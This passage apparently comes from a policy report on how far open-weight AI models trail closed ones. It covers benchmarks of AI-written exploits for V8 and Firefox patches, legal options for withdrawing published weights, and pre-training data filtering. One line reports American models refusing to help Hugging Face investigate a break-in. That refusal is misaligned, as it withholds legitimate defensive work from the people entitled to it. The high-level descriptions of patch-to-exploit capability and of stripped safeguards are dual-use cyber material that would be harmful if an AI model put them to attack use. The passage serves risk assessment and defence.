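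A newer model makes older ones less dangerous only if people use it for defence, for example to find and fix flaws that an older model could exploit. The best closed models usually reach a given level of skill before any open-weight model does, and the lag between them is the head start for defenders who can use the closed models.

### How researchers measure the lag

*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag at a series of test scores, set 5% apart on most of its benchmarks. For each score, it compares the release dates of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. It leaves out scores that only closed models have reached, because those gaps have not ended yet. This is hard to avoid, but it probably makes the lag look shorter, since the missing scores include those that open-weight models are slowest to reach.

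Another method starts from an open-weight model and finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60. The 3.4-month gap measures how old GLM-5.2's level of ability was, not how long open-weight models would take to match Fable 5.

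CAISI, the US government's testing centre, rated GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI used item response theory to combine its test results. This statistical method from educational testing estimates a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions and which ones the candidate gets right. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

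Being four months behind can still mean a large difference in ability. One of CAISI's cyber tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to write code that exploits the flaw. The test counts up to sixteen achievements per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 managed 21.4% of these achievements, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders.

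The UK's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks. One of these has about 20 machines and involves a 32-step attack, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far into that network as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

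AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. An attacker who can take over when the model gets stuck may need it only for its hacking skill, so the four-month figure may be the better guide for that attacker.

### Why the estimates differ

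Measurements from the autumn of 2026 differ too. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI tested the same model and put it about four months behind the American frontier, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Hugging Face's autumn report, as covered by 凤凰网, gave a lag of two to five months for open models' performance in general.

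| Estimate | Date | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average of leading models | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General tests, GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
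| CAISI, in Blanco | September 2026 | Cyber tests, GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Hugging Face | Autumn 2026 | General performance | 2 to 5 |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Developers can train models on public tests, deliberately or by accident, because the questions and answers are online. CAISI found GLM-5.2 almost level with the best American models on school mathematics competitions, which are public. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. An index with more private tests will therefore tend to show a longer lag.

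Test settings can matter even more. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 through ExploitBench twice. In the first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16 and GLM-5.2 scored 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three settings for how the software handled the model's reasoning and ran both models again. This time GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

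An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have reported that the new model was worse than the old one. The second run is more believable because GLM-5.2's new score, 21.0% of the maximum, is very close to CAISI's 21.4%, and GLM-5.3's score is not far below Z.ai's own figure of about 8.70.

Researchers measuring the lag also have to choose which date counts as a model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but didn't release the weights until 4 September, so the lag is three weeks longer if it is measured to the release of the weights. Developers may also use a closed model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. The lag behind all models, including unreleased ones, is therefore longer than the lag behind publicly available models.

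Equal scores may not mean equal usefulness either. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, and that benchmarks do not capture this well. If so, most of these figures understate the lag for someone who needs a model to handle unfamiliar problems.

The lag between open and closed models shows no clear trend. AISI found that it shrank on cyber tasks up to July, while Epoch AI's average on its general index rose from three months to four. Extending a line through so few points is risky. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post from the middle of the year, fitted a line to one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Its author warned that a single benchmark gave an incomplete picture and repeated the exercise on eighteen. Amazon's tests of Ergo,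 published in the week of the predicted date, still showed closed models well ahead on long software tasks, although an open-weight model led on DeepSWE.

### Old weights can gain ability

Comparing ranks also ignores that people can keep training a released model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain came from post-training, the practice and correction that a model gets after the first and usually most expensive phase of training. For GLM-5.3, this included practising cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

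GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks on ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, within two hours each, while GLM-5.2 had solved 29. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level of exploit on eight of the 41 flaws in V8, and GLM-5.2 on none.

The base model of GLM-5.2 could support much more dangerous skills than the finished model showed in June, and anyone could download GLM-5.2 and train it further. Few people could have done what Z.ai did, because they would have needed enough processors to train a model with 753 billion parameters, thousands of suitable practice tasks, and experienced staff. Outsiders might also have had to start from the finished version, whereas Z.ai started from its own base model. But a rival company or a government could probably manage it, and smaller groups could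 try the same with smaller models.

Users can also improve a model's performance without training it. The changes that improved GLM-5.3's score in Japan also raised GLM-5.2's from 2.80 to 3.37, with the same weights. noze gives another example from CyberGym, a test in which models have to trigger known bugs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3.45% of attempts when given the least information about the bug and in 17.12% when given the most. An attacker who has studied a target can supply that kind of information.

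Hardware also becomes less of a limit over time. A program called colibri runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed. It is slow, but some attacks don't need speed. The Japanese institute also noted reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud servers, in which case the victim pays for the hardware.

A test on the day of release therefore gives only a minimum for what people will eventually do with the weights. A later test may reveal dangers that the developer can no longer act on because people have already downloaded the weights.

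### What it costs to replace a deleted model

If a government managed to delete every copy of a dangerous model, people who wanted its abilities would need another model that could do the same things, and such models get cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months, a 750-fold drop. At the average rate, it would have fallen less than 50-fold.

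These are the costs of using a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate. If it fell as fast, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $7.7 million after one year and $600,000 after two. This is only an illustration, because the price of answers can also fall when chips for running models improve or profit margins shrink.

Most people who lost a model would wait for somebody else to publish a replacement rather than train one themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier. AISI found that open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model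 did not get as far.

Deleting a model therefore delays the danger, probably by a few months to a few years, unless other developers also stop publishing models of the same strength. For a leading open-weight model the delay is likely to be short, because several companies are competing to release the next one. A few months can still be useful if there is work defenders can do in that time.

### Exploits, patches and the time in between

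Anthropic had planned for this kind of delay. It kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that similarly capable models had arrived. The researchers had tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it could build complete exploits by itself.

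Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known V8 flaws in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test, on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments worry about open weights. But the main finding does not depend on Anthropic's word. In a test in Japan that allowed one attempt per flaw, GLM-5.3 got V8 to run code of the attacker's choice for seven of 41 flaws. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has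 recorded for an openly available model.

The tests ran V8 alone, without the sandbox that a real browser uses to contain an attack, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into one Chrome browser in eight. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them in training. On harder measures, it was still well behind the newest closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

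An exploit loses most of its value once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. If GLM-5.3 could write only those fifty exploits, its danger would fade within weeks for anyone who updates their browser. But the model can also work on flaws found later.

An attacker can use a security fix to locate the flaw, since the fix changes the faulty code. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take scarce experts. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them without help. An open-weight model can now do this too. Ament, Edelman and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026). Mozilla had published these fixes in its source code but had not yet shipped them, so even users who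 installed every update on the first day would have been exposed.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the company usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Attackers can still read the changed code, however, so the precaution is less useful once a model can work out the bug from that code.

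An old model that can turn patches into exploits will stay dangerous as long as software makers keep patching flaws it can exploit and users take longer to update than attackers take to write the exploit. That could change if software makers delivered fixes to users as soon as they published them, or if better models removed the easier flaws in advance, leaving the old model little to exploit.

Firefox is the most encouraging example. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix.) If Mozilla is right, GLM-5.3 may eventually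 be unable to find anything useful to an attacker in an up-to-date Firefox.

Mozilla has specialist staff and can send an update to all its users, but not everyone who writes or runs software has these advantages. Finding flaws has also become easier at a faster rate than fixing them has. In mid-August, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws that its models had helped find, and 2,383 of them were still under embargo. The proportion under embargo should fall, since the register was only days old, but somebody has to check and repair each flaw. Checking can take considerable work. In an experiment by CyberGym's makers, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed zero-days.

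Some organisations may never catch up. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument holds for software that updates itself, but not for a hospital scanner that runs on a ten-year-old operating system. An old model may stay useful to attackers for as long as that scanner is connected.

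### Biological weapons and other harms without a patch

If a model could reliably help someone make a dangerous virus, that help would probably still work ten years later, because nobody can fix human bodies the way a software company can repair a billion computers in a few days. New vaccines, new treatments and stricter checks by companies that sell DNA could reduce the danger, but they take years and do not follow automatically from the release of better AI models.

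This matters most for the first open-weight model that can give such help. A weaker model stays too weak to give it unless somebody trains it further, so waiting does no harm. Once a capable enough model is out, waiting does little to help.

The public evidence does not establish that GLM-5.2 has crossed that line. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. But the test did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer could delay an attacker.

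Fraud and fake sexual images are less catastrophic, but newer models do not remove those dangers either. An image generator from 2022 can still put a classmate's face on a naked body. Viewers may have become more sceptical, but that does little to help the victim. Fraudulent emails keep working on people who have not learned to distrust them, including some who never will.

### What attackers have done so far

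Within about a week of the release of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Jason Baker, a security consultant who described these discussions, said that many of the AI-written exploits researchers had found in real use were not very good. He thought most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI on a much larger scale.

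Early reports on GLM-5.3 were also less alarming than its test results. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, saw little public evidence of serious attacks more than a month after the weights came out. But a month is a short time, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, particularly if it ran on the attacker's own machine.

By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The rise began in the month that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so the release may have contributed. But the resold access was presumably to closed models, so open weights cannot account for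 all of the rise, and attackers may also have become better at using the tools they already had.

Defenders have used the same weights. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, because leading American models had refused to help due to their safeguards. Nobody has a good count of the attacks that open-weight models have prevented, so it is hard to weigh the defensive uses against the harmful ones.

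The British centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. If so, most victims had not taken precautions already available to them. An older model could have exploited many of the same weaknesses, and it will still be able to next year wherever nobody has fixed them.

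## Can law take back weights that are already public?

Some released models will stay useful to attackers for years, so governments have a reason to want them back. Their legal tools mostly work on companies they can find and fine, but many people who hold copies of a popular model are individuals who are hard to find.

### Licences

A licence is the copyright owner's permission to copy and use the files. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change, pass on and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai could put its next model under stricter terms or stop offering this one, but people who already have GLM-5.2 would keep their permission and could go on giving copies to others.

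The Apache License 2.0, another common choice, makes its copyright permission "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The largest WizardLM-2 model came with this licence, so taking down the files did not end anyone's permission to share them. The MIT License contains neither word, and lawyers have argued over whether an owner can revoke a permission that nobody paid for. A court would probably side with users who had relied on the permission to build products. American copyright law lets authors cancel a licence after 35 years, but not for works that employees make as part of their job, which presumably include most models.

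Meta's Llama licences are stricter. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the permission, and the user must then delete the model. This gives Meta a claim against people it can identify, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (*Beyond the Binary*, 2025) doubt that such terms do much to prevent misuse. They cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

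Licence terms work better against large businesses. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's licence requires big hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. Cloud companies that sell access to Kimi K3 have to advertise it, so Moonshot can easily find out which ones need an agreement.

It is also doubtful whether copyright protects weights. American copyright law protects only the work of human authors, and a computer sets the weights automatically during training. If weights have no copyright, the licence is at most a contract, and it would not bind someone who gets the file from a friend without agreeing to its terms.

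### Why US export rules leave published weights alone

US export rules generally do not apply to published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a public website. As with prior art, the test is public access, regardless of the number of readers.

Regulators have made exceptions that keep some encryption software under control after publication, along with gun-making files posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer or similar machine. The Commerce Department could presumably write a similar exception for weights. Developers would then have to check who their users were, which the law and policy site Just Security says would destroy the core of open access. An exception could stop an American company from posting a new model for the whole world, but it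 would not bring back copies already abroad.

The department came closest to a general control on weights with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which took effect on 13 January 2025 and covered the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to *The Parting Blow*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, exporters needed a licence for every destination, and officials would normally approve applications for a group of favoured countries and refuse the rest. Published open-weight models were exempt because the export rules don't cover published software. Most models derived from them were also exempt.

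Under the exemption, a company could have released its weights to everyone in the world without a licence, but it would probably have been refused a licence to send the same weights to one customer in a country outside the favoured group. This inconsistency never mattered in practice, because two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

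Export rules are even less useful against Chinese models, because Americans import them. The usual threat against a Chinese developer is the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a company on the list, but they may still download what it publishes. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu. Z.ai still released GLM-5.2, and the department's testing centre downloaded it.

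Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The order against Anthropic worked because the company held the only official copies of its models and ran them itself. For Chinese developers, the chokepoint is computing power. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips on 16 November 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users. This may delay Z.ai's next model, but anyone who has GLM-5.3 can keep running it.

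China could also act before release. Sharma mentions reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. Such controls would probably be the most effective of the measures under discussion, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese. But they too would apply only to future releases.

### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The European Commission has a more direct power, at least on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. Under Article 93 it may ask a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". If the provider does not comply, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of its worldwide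 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The power in Article 93 also applies to open-weight developers, although the Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. A model loses that exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not separately for models. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A developer could do this for a model by deleting its download page and asking other hosts to do the same. Recall means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. This makes sense for a hospital scanner with AI built in, but a person who sends back a copy of a file can keep another, and the developer cannot disable the file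 on someone else's computer. The developer could probably only publish a warning and ask the customers it knows about to stop using the model.

Another gap in the definition of recall is that it concerns systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that runs the model is a deployer and would presumably obey a recall, but a hobbyist is not covered. A criminal gang might count as a deployer, but it would be very unlikely to comply.

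The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models seems to reflect this. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the model. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the Act.

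### The American review that leaves out open weights

A government has the most power over a model before publication, when one company holds all the copies. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration had still not published the framework, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

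The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a group of start-ups, against restrictions on Chinese models. He thinks the campaign won more than it should have. A クラウド Watch headline, *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), calls the exclusion a strange place to draw the line.

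MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark. A contractor's mistake during a security test let version 1.1, a closed model, get onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. Meta could repair version 1.1 after release, but it could not repair downloaded copies of version 1.2. A review before release would therefore matter more for version 1.2, which the framework apparently leaves out.

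A bill in the House of Representatives has a similar limitation. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to do so. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, adds that they would also have to report certain incidents and preserve evidence, including model weights. But a company cannot build a reliable switch into a file that users are free to modify, so for an open-weight model the order could end only the company's own service.

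### Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

In late August 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). Other ideas reported that summer included adding Moonshot AI to the Entity List and issuing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* reports that nearly 200 companies opposed restrictions, arguing that banning downloads would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading.

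By 18 November the administration had not imposed any of this. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a milder idea under discussion, which would require companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, said it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. Disclosure might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would not affect anyone who uses a model in secret.

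Sharma doubts that a real ban on downloads would be lawful. One obstacle may be the 1977 emergency powers law, the basis for most American sanctions, which does not let the president regulate imports of "informational materials". In 2020 courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the government's first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether weights would count as informational materials.

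Congress has so far restricted only what public bodies buy and use. For instance, the defence budget law of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill described by MeriTalk, would bar all federal agencies from using AI from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries, unless Congress and the White House budget office approved.

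*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two later proposals that also cover products built on Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), introduced on 1 October 2026, would make federal agencies remove such software and stop buying it. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. It would also cover "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a banned model through further training, distillation, compression or merging. Neither proposal was law in mid-October.

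The section on derivative models seriously tries to cover copies under new names, but it will be hard to enforce. Investigators can often tell that one model came from another by comparing their weights. Distillation leaves less evidence because the new model is trained on the old one's answers rather than built from its weights. Honest contractors will mostly comply even if no one could catch them, because they don't want to lose Pentagon business.

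Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), targets companies in China and Russia that copy closed American models through distillation. *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (Bloomberg News, 2026) describes a draft that would have the government identify these companies and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them. On 22 April, a committee voted to send an amended version to the full House, the last step recorded in *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). A sanctioned developer might lose customers and access to chips, but the models it had already published would still work.

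### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing, but how far it protects weights may depend partly on a dispute over guns.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including one for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told it to stop publishing them for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and, for a few months, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

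The company sued, and in February 2026 it lost in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the court held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not "purely functional code" that nobody uses or means to use to express anything. Krause borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is not speech, even though it may be the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one.

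The judges did not decide whether the gun files are speech, because the company had said too little about what each file contained and how people used it, and had declined a chance to add more. Courts in the region must now consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, but that the outcome would depend on how expressive judges find their code.

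Earlier courts had been more willing to treat code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs, the Sixth Circuit held that source code, the version of a program that people can read, is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, a comparison Krause rejected because a score has no purely functional use. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech between programmers, even in the form that normally only machines read. But it upheld the law against distributing the program because the law regulated what the program did.

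Weights would be hard to classify under any of these tests. Nobody reads billions of numbers to find out what the developer thinks, and most people download weights to make a computer do something, so they resemble functional code. But researchers also publish weights so that others can examine them and check their results, which looks more like communication. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the same file might be speech when one laboratory shares it with another but not when a criminal sells it as a hacking tool. Even if a court treated weights as speech, *Corley* shows that the government could still win.

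The Supreme Court may settle some of this. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and argues that the appeals courts now disagree on this. New Jersey filed its brief opposing the petition on 25 November, and the docket does not yet record a decision on whether to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

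Meanwhile the files are still online. The company resumed publication in 2020 and now screens visitors, excluding people abroad and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. New Jersey has changed who can get the files from this website, but it has had much less effect on the copies already in circulation. When the company first posted the Liberator in 2013, Forbes reported 100,000 downloads in two days, before the State Department told the company to take the files down.

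### The hydrogen bomb article

An older case shows what happens to a ban when other people publish the same information. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March federal judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from printing the article, a step American courts almost never take.

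During the case, a researcher found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The government said someone had declassified the report by mistake, and it had the report taken off the shelves. Warren left the ban in place. On 16 September, a small newspaper called the *Madison Press Connection* printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, about the bomb's design. The government dropped *United States v. Progressive* the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in its November issue.

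No higher court decided whether the ban was lawful. The government dropped the case because the ban no longer protected anything, and that practical reason would apply equally to weights. Warren's order bound the magazine and those working with it, but not Hansen, who had worked out the design separately and sent his letter to several people.

The ban still delayed the article by about six months. A court would have much less time with a model, since people can make thousands of copies on the first day. The government might also have a stronger case for acting. Readers of Morland's article needed plutonium and a weapons industry to build a bomb, whereas someone with the weights of a capable hacking model needs only a computer.

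### How far a ban could reach

MacCarthy thinks people give up on enforcement too easily. Governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals still get them, and he argues that they could drive a dangerous model underground in the same way. Most users would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all these companies are subject to American law.

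He is probably right about ordinary users. If the United States banned GLM-5.3 tomorrow, Hugging Face would remove the page, the large clouds would stop offering the model, and a company like Airbnb would avoid it. Investors would not want to fund a start-up that depended on it. Few people would bother to find a copy elsewhere when they could legally use another model.

The effect of a ban on hosting would also depend on the model's size. Few people own the servers that GLM-5.3 normally needs, so a cloud company that refused to run it would block many who had the file. But the company would first have to notice that a customer was running the model, since customers can usually run whatever they like on a rented server. The ban would not stop people who already had a copy of a model small enough to run on a laptop.

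A government could go further and make it a crime to possess certain weights. Most businesses and hobbyists would then delete them, and prosecutors could charge a hacker with possession even if they could not prove an attack. But police would need a reason to search each disk, and even GLM-5.2 fits on a portable drive the size of a wallet. Possession laws have not eliminated child abuse images, though they have made keeping such images much riskier.

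MacCarthy accepts that the real difficulty is people and servers outside American jurisdiction, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. An agreement could close the main Chinese download sites as well as the American ones, which a US ban alone cannot do. Hosts in other countries could still offer the model unless their governments joined, and copies on offline drives would still be as hard to find.

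## Can weights be released in a form that limits later misuse?

A ban has little effect on copies on private disks, so some researchers want to make weights less dangerous before anyone downloads them. Because users can remove ordinary safeguards from downloaded weights, lasting protection has to depend on what knowledge the model contains, how hard the model is to change, or what is required to run it.

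### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first phase of training, when it processes trillions of fragments of text. If the developer first removes documents about, say, making viruses more infectious from the training data, the model should learn little about the subject. If someone later removes the model's safeguards, it will no longer refuse to help with the subject, but it will lack the knowledge to do so.

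The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. To save money on filtering, they first used a list of suspicious terms to pick out candidate documents, then ran a small AI classifier on only those. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

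To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of it, about as much text as two thousand books, and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), filtering can resist such attacks more than ten times better than defences added after training. The institute helped run the experiment, so its assessment is not independent, but the group published its models and others can check the results.

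The result may not carry over to leading models. GLM-5.3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need stricter filters. The filter also removed many harmless documents. A developer may discover that a filter is bad only at the end of a long training run, and then has to start again. The experiment measured background knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, not the ability to make a weapon, which is harder to test.

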